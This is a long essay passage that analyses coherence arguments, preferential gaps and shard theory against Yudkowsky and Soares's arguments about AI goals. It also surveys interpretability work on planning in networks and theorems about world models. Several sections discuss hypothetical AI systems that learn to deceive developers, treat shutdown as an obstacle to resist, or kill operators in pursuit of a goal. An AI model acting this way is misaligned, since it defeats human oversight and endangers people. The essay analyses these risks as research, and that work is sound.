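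A better reply is that the rule gradually makes the agent look coherent. Once it has chosen the egg over the album, it must act as though it preferred the egg to the album minus a dollar. Thornley accepts that after a sufficiently wide range of choices the agent's behaviour would fit complete preferences, but says that this could take a very long time or never happen. He now also grants that advanced AI systems may have some reason to develop transitive preferences, because he doubts that they will know all their trades in advance. One commenter described a series of offers that costs an agent money if its preferences are incomplete and it cannot foresee the offers.

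His readers disagreed about whether capable systems would have preferential gaps. One thought that a reflective AI would work out which option it valued more, because the computation takes few resources. Another suggested that gaps might remain in systems that lack the resources to compare everything, that copy human values with the gaps included, or that do nothing in unfamiliar situations. A third compared an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee whose members each maximise a different utility function, so that the agent prefers one option to another only when the committee agrees. This reader said that the comparison fits the shard picture very well. The same reader expected shards to start out more like reflexes and to face some pressure to become individually coherent as they grew more sophisticated.

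We can detect a preferential gap from an agent's choices. If we offer many fresh copies of the agent a choice between the egg and the album, some may take the egg and others the album. If we add a dollar to the egg, copies of an indifferent agent will all take the egg, but copies of an agent with a gap may still split between the two. Thornley's objection is therefore about behaviour, although it sounds psychological.

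### Whether the choice of outcomes is a claim about internals

The two-level reading has a problem however we define outcomes. If outcomes are whole histories, calling an agent coherent is a claim purely about its behaviour, but any behaviour satisfies it. If outcomes are coarser, such as items, cities or sums of money, the claim rules out some behaviour, but only because we have assumed that the agent cares about those things, and that assumption seems to be about the agent's internals.

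A commenter called Lucius objected to Thornley that decision theory treats agents as black boxes, so it makes no difference whether an agent has its preferences written down or makes them up as it goes along. Thornley answered with an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. A coherence argument is supposed to let us predict whether the agent will stop. The agent should stop if it cares about flavours, but it has no reason to if it cares about sequences of trades. So we have to specify the objects of preference before we can use the argument to predict anything, but Thornley added that we can do this without looking inside the agent.

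He is right that the specification need not be internal. If two systems always behave alike, "Its choices fit a utility function over flavours" must be true of both or neither. We can also gather behavioural evidence about which outcomes matter. We could offer Ngo's traveller a single choice between staying in San Francisco and paying $150 for the whole circuit. An agent that values round trips will pay. An agent that drifted into the circuit one trade at a time may stay at home, and we can then reasonably count its earlier circuit as a loss. Shah's construction would still provide a utility function for either response, so this evidence does not prove that the outcomes must be described as cities. But describing them as cities is simpler and predicts choices we have not yet seen, whereas a function built from the agent's whole policy only restates that policy.

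Grace's version is harder to fit into the two-level reading. She makes an internal claim when she says that whether an agent is coherent depends on its real preferences, so two agents could behave identically on every input and only one of them be coherent. But her prediction that incoherent agents will change is about behaviour, because a tendency to resolve conflicts, given time and the means to do so, is a disposition to behave in a certain way. The two cars behave alike only for a while, and their behaviour differs if we include what happens after an hour's argument.

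She also mentions two sources of pressure outside the agent. Competitors may drive out an agent that wastes money, and designers may correct one that defeats their purposes. If an owner would never pay more than $13 for a red ball and her AI pays $15 on Tuesdays, the owner has a reason to change the AI even if its preferences, including the one about Tuesdays, are consistent. What counts as a loss depends on the market or the owner, so the argument can ignore what the agent wants. Predicting the result of a particular correction requires knowing more than the agent's behaviour, because networks that behave identically can respond differently to the same training.

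A defender of the two-level reading can therefore treat the needed assumption as a restriction on behaviour. The assumption is still substantial, and shard theory bears on whether it is true. The agent with two shards and three rooms was coherent over item-room pairs but not over items alone. If one person expects advanced AI to be coherent over items regardless of the room, and another expects the room to keep mattering, they disagree about what the AI will do.

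### Measurements on language models

Researchers can avoid the dilemma by choosing a set of outcomes and testing whether a model's preferences over them are coherent. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 written descriptions of outcomes. They asked each question in both orders and fitted a model in which every outcome x has an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

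P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the better one about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. Preferences assigned at random would form a cycle in a quarter of triples of outcomes, but Mazeika and colleagues estimated the probability of a cycle at below 1 per cent in the largest models. As models grew, the utility of a lottery also came closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as the independence axiom requires. These results count against the claim that current models have no stable preferences over ordinary outcomes. But they come from answers to hypothetical questions, and a model might answer these consistently yet base its actions on something else when carrying out a task.

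The same researchers also trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal activations, to predict the fitted utilities. The probes worked better in larger models. The activations therefore contain information about how much a model favours an outcome. But a probe could succeed just because the network represents features that correlate with its preferences, such as whether anyone dies. To show that this information is a goal representation, researchers would also have to alter it and find that the model's pursuit of the outcome changed.

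The forced choice between two options has drawn criticism. A model that always picks the option listed first will appear indifferent once researchers average over both orders. The fitted utility model also places every outcome on a single scale, so it assumes completeness and cannot represent one of Thornley's gaps. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the cultural values models express in surveys vary considerably with question format. If preferences over outcomes vary in the same way, a model's utilities depend on question format as well as on other features of the context.

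*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) appears to point in the opposite direction. Hägele and colleagues gave models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, the same task many times and divided the error into bias, which comes from consistent mistakes, and variance, which comes from inconsistency between attempts. They define incoherence as variance divided by total error. If a model's total error is 0.20, of which 0.15 is variance, its incoherence is 0.75. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. The effect of size depended on the task, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

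This is compatible with *Utility Engineering*, because "incoherence" here means inconsistency between attempts at one task, not a conflict between preferences. The agent that pays three cents to go round the three rooms makes the same mistake every time, so its error is all bias and its incoherence is zero, even though no utility function over the rooms fits its choices. Conversely, a model could rank outcomes consistently and still fail a long programming task differently on each attempt, because small early mistakes change what it does later. The finding about long tasks is relevant to the pessimists' forecast, since an AI would have to stay on course for many steps to carry out a catastrophic plan. But the finding comes from models released in 2025, and later models can complete much longer tasks.

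## The pessimists' claims about internal search and goals

A coherence argument need not mention what goes on inside an agent. But Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely on coherence arguments alone. When they write about search, planning and "inner" optimisation, they are often describing mechanism. At other times they use the same words for anything that reliably brings about an outcome, including things that have no mind.

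### An optimiser defined by its internals

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues, defines an optimiser entirely by its internals. A system is an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because it does not search for anything. The chess planner is an optimiser, but the lookup table that always makes the same moves is not.

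The definition combines internal search with a goal representation, and neither is the same as having a plan. A heat-seeking missile has an internal signal for its target's direction, and changing that signal would redirect it, but the missile does not compare routes. A driver who has memorised the way to work has a plan, yet may never have considered another route. So finding a goal or a plan inside a network does not show that the network searches.

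Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the objective inside a system from its "behavioural objective", the one an observer would infer from what the system does. Two of these five researchers have worked at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, but they are a different group, so we cannot assume that the pessimists mean the same thing by "optimiser".

### What Yudkowsky and Soares assert

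Five texts are especially useful here. In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated how hard alignment is on a chat server, and Soares moderated. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Soares wrote *Deep Deceptiveness* and *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* in 2023. *The Road to Wanting* is from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

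| Statement | Source | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| A fairly simple core structure explains why general intelligence works | *AGI Ruin* | Internal |
| Training on a loss function does not create an internal copy of it that the AI then pursues | *AGI Ruin* | Training claim about internals |
| Harmless, general patterns of thought can combine to produce deception | *Deep Deceptiveness* | Internal, with a prediction about behaviour |
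| Minds work better as they replace fixed rules with a model of the world and a search over plans | *The Road to Wanting* | Internal, with a claim about its effect on performance |
| Training that produces a good driver of red cars will tend to produce a good driver of blue cars | Ngo and Yudkowsky | Training claim about behaviour |
| An AI that succeeds at long tasks will keep returning to some target despite obstacles | *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* | Behavioural |
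| A machine whose outputs lead to more paperclips is dangerous however it finds them | Ngo and Yudkowsky | Behavioural |

The claim about a core structure is the one most clearly about a system's internals, because a lookup table that gave the same answers as a person would not contain this structure. Yudkowsky uses the claim to explain why people can walk on the Moon, although evolution never trained their ancestors to do anything similar. He sees no similarly simple core for alignment, so he expects an AI's abilities to carry over to situations far from its training better than its good behaviour does.

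In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky contrasted "deep problem-solving patterns" with the many shallow patterns he thought GPT-3 had memorised. He could imagine an AI that proved the ABC conjecture in number theory by combining shallow patterns with a lot of search, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. Such an AI might be much safer than one that had learned the deep patterns, even if both proved the same theorem. But the difference should also show in behaviour, since the shallow system would fail on problems slightly outside its training.

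Yudkowsky doubted that simply enlarging GPT-3 would produce a true general intelligence. Language models have since become far more capable than GPT-3, but developers now also train them with reinforcement learning, so their progress does not show whether shallow patterns would have been enough.

Yudkowsky said that these claims hold by default, not by necessity. When Ngo summarised him as saying that an AI "will need to" search in a general way to solve hard problems, he objected that almost nothing is necessary across all possible designs. One could in principle build a car-driving system that couldn't drive blue cars. But he argued that the first good driver of red cars that gradient descent finds will probably drive blue ones too, because the two tasks have so much in common. To refute this, one would have to show that training tends to produce systems with one ability and not the other,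 rather than just describe an imaginary one.

Soares says more about how the parts of a mind might combine. Suppose developers train an AI to suppress any thought that leads towards deceiving them. The AI still has general habits, such as restating a problem in an abstract form, solving it there and translating the answer back. None of these habits is deceptive, and removing them would cripple the AI. But if deceiving the developers would help the AI achieve something, Soares expects that it may discover this by combining such habits in a new way that the training did not cover. He illustrates the idea with a detailed story about an AI directing a biology laboratory, though he says he does not expect real AI reasoning to look like it. The general claim is still about internals, because it concerns which patterns of thought a system contains and how they interact.

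Like Turner, the pessimists do not think training puts one neat goal into the network. Yudkowsky says that training hard on an exact loss function, which measures the errors that training reduces, does not by itself make an AI represent that function and pursue it. He and Turner both point out that people do not pursue genetic fitness. Soares thinks an AI's real targets are more likely to be "a tangled web of correlates" of what its programmers intended. This is close to what a shard theorist would expect.

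Turner and Yudkowsky draw different conclusions from the gap between reward and learned values, though both could be correct. Turner sees it as a reason not to fear an AI obsessed with reward. Yudkowsky sees it as a reason to think that developers do not know how to give an AI any particular goal. In *AGI Ruin* he says that they have no general method for putting a chosen property inside a system or checking that it is there, because a loss function measures only outward behaviour.

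### Wanting defined by steering

Other passages avoid claims about mechanism. *The Road to Wanting* contrasts a rock rolling down a hill with an object that keeps changing course on its way down to avoid getting stuck in ravines. It calls only the second object's behaviour "wantlike". A thermostat that keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F also shows wantlike behaviour. It need not contain a number for the temperature, since a strip of two metals that bends as it warms can trip the switches.

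Soares defines wanting in the same way. If an AI brings about an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, he says that it wants that outcome "in the behaviorist sense", and he makes no claim about its internal states. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, we would not normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. On this definition, either the chess planner and the lookup table both want to win or neither does.

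Yudkowsky went further in his discussion with Ngo. He suggested imagining a paperclip maximiser as a faulty time machine whose outputs in fact lead to more paperclips. The machine has no thoughts, but if killing its operators would lead to more paperclips, its outputs may kill them. Yudkowsky concluded that the danger comes from facts about the world and how effectively something exploits them, not from the details of how it finds its outputs. When Ngo asked whether a system could plan without being consequentialist (without selecting outputs for what they lead to), he replied that "what's consequentialist isn't the system that does the work" but the work itself.

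This affects how we should read his remarks about search. He had earlier told Ngo that "the search itself" is dangerous when strong enough, and he counts natural selection and the imaginary time machine as examples of the same kind of optimisation, though neither contains a part that draws up plans and compares them. He describes hard problems as ones that involve finding an input whose results score highly. This describes the problem but doesn't specify whether the solver represents the score.

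Yudkowsky's account of a cat is even further from a single planner with one goal. When a cat fails to catch a mouse, small changes occur all over its brain, and the altered patterns guide what it does later. Past successes and failures have shaped these patterns so that they all favour catching the mouse, although there may be no obvious search at the time. Shard theorists could accept nearly all of this. He added that people also search more explicitly, which is partly why people have spaceships and cats do not.

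Yudkowsky described coherence similarly. Someone who pays five apples for something on Monday, sells it for two oranges on Tuesday and then trades the oranges for four apples has wasted an apple. Training that removes such waste will adjust many small parts of the system until they work well together. Yudkowsky compared the result to the photons in a laser, which all travel in the same direction although nothing inside the laser enforces this at every point. So he did not think that coherent behaviour requires a central mechanism that checks every decision against a utility function.

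The two-level reading fits these passages, but the pessimists also use steering as evidence about what is inside. *The Road to Wanting* recounts how the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved a cricket 40 times while a digger wasp was inspecting her burrow. Each time, the wasp dragged the cricket back to the entrance and went inside to inspect again. In another colony of the same species, a wasp gave up the inspection after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. The essay says that the second wasp behaved as if she had learned from experience, but acknowledges that she might have been following slightly more flexible rules.

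The essay makes a bolder claim about larger brains, which is that a system gains a great deal as it moves from reflexes towards updating a model of the world, predicting the effects of actions and searching for strategies that would bring about the states it imagines. A driver who has learned the map, for example, can plan new routes instead of following one memorised list of turns. The essay describes the improved system as a model of the world with a "plan-searching engine embodying an outcome evaluator", which is close to the definition that Hubinger and colleagues gave. The essay adds that the change can be gradual, since a mouse's larger brain would not have been worth the energy it uses if planning were useless below the human level.

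Soares does something similar, though more cautiously. After saying that he makes no claim about internal states, he finds it "a little hard to imagine" that a system could make long-term plans and stick to them without containing some fairly strong optimisation. This is a claim about internals, though he presents it as a likely explanation of behaviour and not as part of his definition of wanting.

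### Which conclusions depend on the internal claims

Yudkowsky asks readers of his conversation with Ngo not to call any one of his replies his main argument, because what he says depends on what the other person finds hard to accept. So we have to check whether each conclusion depends on the claims about internals.

To claim that a capable AI would resist being shut down, we need a reason to think that it would overcome obstacles of every kind. An AI that keeps working towards a target whatever gets in its way will treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle, and this inference seems to need no premise about the AI's internals. But a system can steer towards a target while overcoming only some kinds of obstacle, and a more capable AI might do the same. A chess program works towards its target despite its opponent's moves, but as one reader of *Ability to solve long horizon tasks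 correlates with wanting* pointed out, it does nothing if someone overturns the board.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a related objection in the same discussion. Suppose a system is good at answering "Which action would maximise X?" and equally good at answering the same question about Y. It may adapt its suggestions to every obstacle, which would count as wanting X on Soares's definition. But a user could make it want Y by asking about Y instead. Christiano argued that the case for danger requires wants that people can neither control nor test for, and that Soares seemed to switch from one kind of wanting to the other.

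A reader defended Soares by quoting his earlier comment that reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to plan completely in advance. If a biologist planned 12 experiments with ten possible results each, and wanted instructions for every sequence of results, the plan would need a trillion branches. The plan must therefore include something that can reason about each result as it comes in. Another reader answered that one could ask the system for the best next action after each experiment. Soares's point shows that long projects need repeated reasoning, but not that the reasoner has goals of its own.

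Other readers considered the larger system that a model can be part of. Someone might build a program that repeatedly asks a language model for the next step and carries out the answer. The model and program together could steer towards a goal even if the model only answers questions and doesn't steer anything itself. Here too, we have to specify the system's inputs and outputs before we can classify its behaviour. But if the user chose the goal and can change it, the combined system still does not have the kind of wants that Christiano said the argument needs.

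Yudkowsky and Ngo had discussed a similar case in 2021. Ngo proposed a planner that would take any hypothetical situation and goal and write out a plan. He thought such a system might reason about how to achieve goals without trying to achieve any itself. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea made sense and that the system might be somewhat safer. But he warned that training on hypothetical problems might produce a system that cared about more than hypothetical situations, which is a claim about the internals that training produces. He then argued that even the planner Ngo had in mind, with its internals unchanged, would be very dangerous if someone gave it the real world as its hypothetical situation. That argument concerns only what one system does on different inputs.

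Soares did not think that safe behaviour in training would answer these concerns. He argued in *Deep Deceptiveness* that an AI might seem easy to make honest while immature, then find more abstract ways to benefit from deception as its general reasoning improved. This is a prediction about behaviour, but he explains why honesty in simple cases would give way to deception in complex ones by describing the AI's internals. The AI has learned to avoid certain thoughts, and its more general patterns of reasoning can reach the same result without them.

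The rest of the pessimists' case follows the same pattern. If we could observe an AI on every possible input, we could find out without looking inside it whether it would ever deceive or kill people. But we can observe only a small part of its behaviour, so a forecast about the rest needs other support. The pessimists support their forecasts with claims about general problem-solving machinery and about what training tends to produce, and their argument would change without these claims.

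However, none of these conclusions requires a single represented utility function. An AI with many tangled goals could resist shutdown if being switched off would frustrate most of them. The conclusions also don't require explicit internal search if the AI, like the imaginary time machine, reliably produces the outputs that such a search would have found. Yudkowsky's case does require some reason to expect powerful steering in new situations, and he thinks the most likely reason is search general enough to apply to them. A shard theorist could agree that an AI would search this way and still dispute which goals the search would serve.

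One commenter tried to turn the dispute with Soares into a forecast, giving a 70 per cent chance that, by December 2025, AI would be able to write novels that blinded raters preferred to a randomly chosen bookshop novel at least half the time. The commenter also expected AI to handle long tasks of this sort without having general goals that carried over between situations. Other readers replied that the forecast didn't address the hard part, how to measure whether the AI was still only a tool. A good novel would show that the AI could sustain a long project, but not whether the same goals operated elsewhere.

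### Plans, search and goals in trained networks

Researchers have begun to look for these mechanisms directly. They usually read some fact, such as a future move, from a network's activations, then alter the activations to see whether the behaviour changes. The utility probes in Mazeika's study of language models only read the activations.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Turner and colleagues studied a small network that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When it was somewhere else, the network sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the top-right corner. Turner and colleagues found 11 channels, each a grid of activations laid out roughly like the maze, that tracked the cheese's position. By changing these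 activations, they could partly control where the network went, for instance by making it act as if the cheese were in a different place.

These channels meet the definition of a goal representation, because changing them changed what the agent pursued. Turner and colleagues did not find a search over plans. They concluded that the network pursued several goals depending on context, which favours shard theory's picture of many context-triggered influences. But the training had never required the network to choose between the cheese and the corner, so it is not surprising that both tendencies survived. A pessimist could expect the same from a network this small with such narrow training.

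Chess is a better place to look for planning. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero's neural network without the separate program that usually searches through possible moves, using puzzles whose solutions depend on later moves. In positions where the network found a single best line of play, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. Interfering with activations at the squares involved in future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of its present move.

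The network therefore represented at least part of a plan and used it. This is evidence that it did not choose moves only by reacting to features of the current position. But it might have gone straight to one promising line, so the result is not evidence that it generated several plans, scored each one and selected the best. Jenner and colleagues also did not identify a representation of winning that they could alter to make the network pursue something else. Their result favours neither a single represented goal nor a collection of shards.

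The strongest evidence of internal search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level impossible to finish. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays the game. The agent's designers used a general-purpose recurrent network and did not build in a planner or a model of the game.

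Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next move onto it and which way it would push a box off it. The predictions formed paths across the board that developed as the network carried out more internal steps. The researchers could steer the agent towards a different path by altering the relevant activations. The paths seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, which resembled a known search method. The agent also solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving. It acquired this ability at about the stage of training when the plans appeared.

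Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues later partly worked out how a similar Sokoban network extends paths and chooses between them, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). The strength of certain activations acted somewhat like an estimate of how good a path was, and helped determine which of several competing paths the network kept. This comes close to generating, evaluating and selecting plans. But the network did not work like a textbook planner, because it handled each box separately instead of building one representation of the whole board.

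These Sokoban results support the pessimists' claim that training can produce internal search even when developers do not build it in. In 2021, Yudkowsky doubted that AGI would look like GPT-3, partly because he expected a dangerous system to be able to search more deeply when run with more computation, which GPT-3 could not do. The Sokoban agent acquired a modest version of this ability through training.

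These results do not count much against shard theory, however. Lang lists among its claims that shards use a model of the world to bid for whole plans, and the baby's juice shard plans a route to the pouch. The experiments also did not show that the agent had a goal it would pursue outside the game. The marked squares are part of what it sees, and its training rewarded only finding paths to them. An agent that searches over plans could have one goal or many, and the experiments do not show which an AI with a wider range of tasks would have.

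Anthropic has found planning in language models too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended with "grab it", the model's activations contained features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they introduced a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led naturally to that word. Replacing the planned word in this way worked in about 70 per cent of a sample of poems.

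The planned word fits the definition of a goal representation, although the goal lasts for only one line. Altering the planned word changed the line's last word and the words leading up to it. The model had two candidate rhymes, which suggests some selection between possibilities, but Lindsey and colleagues did not show that it wrote and compared complete lines internally. A rhyming goal that the first line triggers and that disappears after the couplet fits the idea of context-triggered influences. It is also compatible with a longer-lasting goal, such as writing a good poem, that this experiment was not designed to find.

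In Anthropic's 2026 experiment, weakening Claude Fable 5's representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour. The experiment concerns a goal that matters more for safety, but it does not show that the model compared plans by how much the grader would like them, or that it pursued the grader's approval in every context.

Researchers would have to alter the same representation in several unrelated tasks to distinguish one represented goal from many context-triggered influences. If a change that redirected an AI's programming work also redirected its scientific research, its advice to users and its response to shutdown, that would support a single goal with wide influence. If the change affected only programming, and other representations governed the other tasks, that would favour the shard picture. The maze study altered a goal in one kind of maze and the poetry study altered one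 in couplets, so neither could show whether the goal also influenced other tasks.

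## Whether capable behaviour reveals what is inside

Looking inside networks is slow, and the experiments so far cover small systems or single tasks. Inferring a system's internals from what it can do would be easier. If only certain mechanisms could produce competent behaviour across many situations, a prediction of such behaviour would also imply a claim about mechanism, and so would not be confined to one level of description.

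The usual argument for inferring internal structure from capable behaviour starts from limits on memory and computation. No machine could hold a lookup table large enough to cover every unfamiliar task, so a system that handles such tasks must reuse the same structure in many situations. Coherence pessimists expect that structure to include a model of the world and a search over plans.

### Block's machine and the limits on memory

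Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives the standard example of the gap between behaviour and mechanism. Block imagines a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have worked out and listed every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's replies are sensible. Each time the person types a line, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine can answer anything sensibly, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

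A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. This disagreement is about the concept of intelligence. Whoever is right, behaviour alone still does not show which mechanism produced it.

Block anticipated the objection that the list would be too long. He supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he was attacking a definition of intelligence. Someone forecasting what real AI systems will be like cannot use this answer. A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so it can keep separate entries for only a minute fraction of those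 conversations. If it replies sensibly to most of them, the same weights must contribute to a vast number of replies.

However, this argument cannot establish what is inside a system from behaviour alone. Block imagined opponents who add to their definition of intelligence that a system must avoid an explosion in the resources it needs. He replied that this concedes his point, because the added condition is about internal processing. The claim that a network "has only a trillion weights" is also about internals, since it is true of the network but false of a lookup table with the same outputs. It is easy to check, and together with the behaviour it rules out some mechanisms. Danks was therefore right that claims at one level can constrain claims at another.

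Ruling out the table still leaves many compact mechanisms, though, including general rules of thumb, a planner, and a set of shards that share a model of the world. Block describes Martians who behave like us but whose psychology works differently, as if their designers had made other engineering choices, and he still counts them as intelligent. Limits on computation don't all favour search either. An exhaustive search needs little memory but a lot of time, so a system that must answer quickly may do better to store some answers and compute the rest.

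Block's chess player Jones plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so he needs hardly any memory. Someone who saw only one board might conclude that Jones was a brilliant planner. An AI that can consult other programs could be misjudged in the same way, because the structure behind its success may be outside the network.

### From agent-like behaviour to agent-like structure

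In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. *Agent structure problem*, a summary of research on his question, states the conjecture that a system which behaves like an agent probably has an agent's structure. "Probably" allows for lookup tables as rare exceptions.

John Wentworth proposed a general way to approach such questions in *Selection Theorems* (2021). A selection theorem shows what kind of agent natural selection, machine learning or economic competition will favour in a broad class of environments. Wentworth hoped such theorems would establish, among other things, what sort of object a goal is and whether it ranks bets, world-states or whole trajectories. *Understanding Selection Theorems* explains that they typically assume some of these features and derive others. Coherence theorems,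 for example, assume a set of outcomes and derive a utility function over it.

The programme does not always lead to a single utility function. Wentworth has also argued that an agent with internal state may have several, and that competition eliminates only strategies that do worse on some of them and better on none. Such an agent resembles the committee that one of Thornley's readers compared to shards.

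DragonGod, in a review posted under Wentworth's proposal, called it the most promising approach of its kind but objected to its starting assumptions. The coherence theorems assume preferences that are complete, never change and don't depend on how the agent reached its present position, and neither people nor financial markets have such preferences. DragonGod also doubted that "agent" was the right category, since a language model after only its first stage of training is powerful but doesn't behave much like an agent. Theorems about agents might therefore not apply to the systems that matter most.

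Wentworth returned to Garrabrant's question in 2022 with *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. In the discussion of the post, one reader suggested possible counterexamples. A nuclear bomb reliably changes the state of many distant objects, but it scatters them into disorder rather than steering them towards a small set of outcomes. A pathogen is a better counterexample, since it might make a whole population cough without containing a plan. The reader added that one could say a planner must have built the pathogen. But that reply puts the agent-like structure in whatever produced the pathogen, just as the intelligence behind Block's machine belonged to its programmers.

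In 2024, a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, tried to formalise the conjecture. Their report, *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, calls Garrabrant's question heavily under-specified. The team asked under which conditions agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure, and whether those conditions occur naturally. The project ended before they found and proved a theorem.

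### Recovering a world model from choices

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved narrower results that concern only models of the world. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, which does not affect the conditions that determine whether it is right. The environment is then changed, for example by making a disease more common or a test less reliable. If the agent's decisions stay close to the best possible across a wide enough range of changes, an observer can use them to work out approximately which variables cause which. The observer does this by finding the mixtures of changes at which the agent switches from one decision to another. The result holds for almost all environments of this type, except finely tuned cases in which a cause makes no difference to expected utility.

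A single decision without consequences for the environment is far from what worries coherence pessimists. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, examined agents that pursue goals over many steps. They made four main assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities that govern the environment do not change over time.
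- The agent receives a goal as an input, and always takes the same action given the same goal and history.
- For every goal with up to n successive parts, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The last assumption is a regret bound, which limits how far the agent falls short of the best policy. An agent with δ = 0.1 achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate on each goal.

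Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that, when n is greater than 1, an observer who can query the policy can estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5, n is 1,001 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.024. Even if δ is 0.9, which allows the agent to achieve only a tenth of the best success rate, the error is at most about 0.071. An agent can therefore fail often and still reveal an accurate model, if it has some competence at very long goals.

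The observer extracts the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose that pressing a worn handle opens a door 30 per cent of the time. The observer asks the agent to press it 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these. "More than r" is the better choice when r is small, and "at most r" is better when r is large. A perfect agent switches when r reaches 30, from which the observer can infer that the probability is about 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.5 can choose the worse option only when r is between 28 and 31, because outside that range the worse option would have less than half the better one's chance of success. Repeating the procedure for other actions and outcomes gives a model of the whole environment.

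Richens and colleagues also show that the result does not extend to agents that care only about what happens immediately after their first action. Such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

One experiment tested a version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely on some goals of every length, which violates the regret bound. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their errors shrank at about the rate in the theorem as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests the result does not depend on an unrealistic standard of competence, although the environment was tiny.

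### Why a recovered model is not yet a mechanism

The theorem proves that a competent policy carries enough information to reconstruct how the environment works. The observer uses only the agent's policy, so a lookup table with the same policy would make the same choices about the door, and the observer would recover the same model from it. By the test that separates the chess planner from its table, the theorem therefore derives one behavioural claim from another, although the phrase "contain world models" sounds like a claim about internals.

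Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning. They point out that the model must also be encoded in a network's activations, because the activations determine the policy. But a network can contain information without having a separate part that holds it, much as a full set of railway timetables contains the distances between towns for anyone who knows the trains' speeds. Richens and colleagues could also recover what the agent itself believes, but only by assuming from the start that it has a world model and acts fairly consistently with it.

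The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970, supposedly proves that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it instead shows, under strong assumptions, that the controller's policy must be deterministic. Such a policy could take the same action in every state, and few people would call that a model. The theorem by Richens and colleagues is much more informative, because the observer obtains actual probabilities.

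The theorem also does not support the idea of a single represented goal. The goal is an input, and the agent must do well on whichever goal it receives, so it is closer to the planner that Ngo proposed to Yudkowsky than to a paperclip maximiser. Richens and colleagues contrast their procedure, which infers a model of the environment from a policy and a goal, with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from the policy and the model. The theorem assumes rather than proves that the agent comes close to maximising its chance of success on each goal. Unlike the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, it requires no axioms about preferences between goals.

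### Results from 2026

Real agents rarely see everything relevant, and many choose partly at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to both cases. The behaviour of an agent that randomises still reveals its environment, but the proof for these agents requires δ to be below one half and gives a less accurate estimate. Cifuentes also showed that the theorem holds for agents that master a narrower range of goals than the original statement required.

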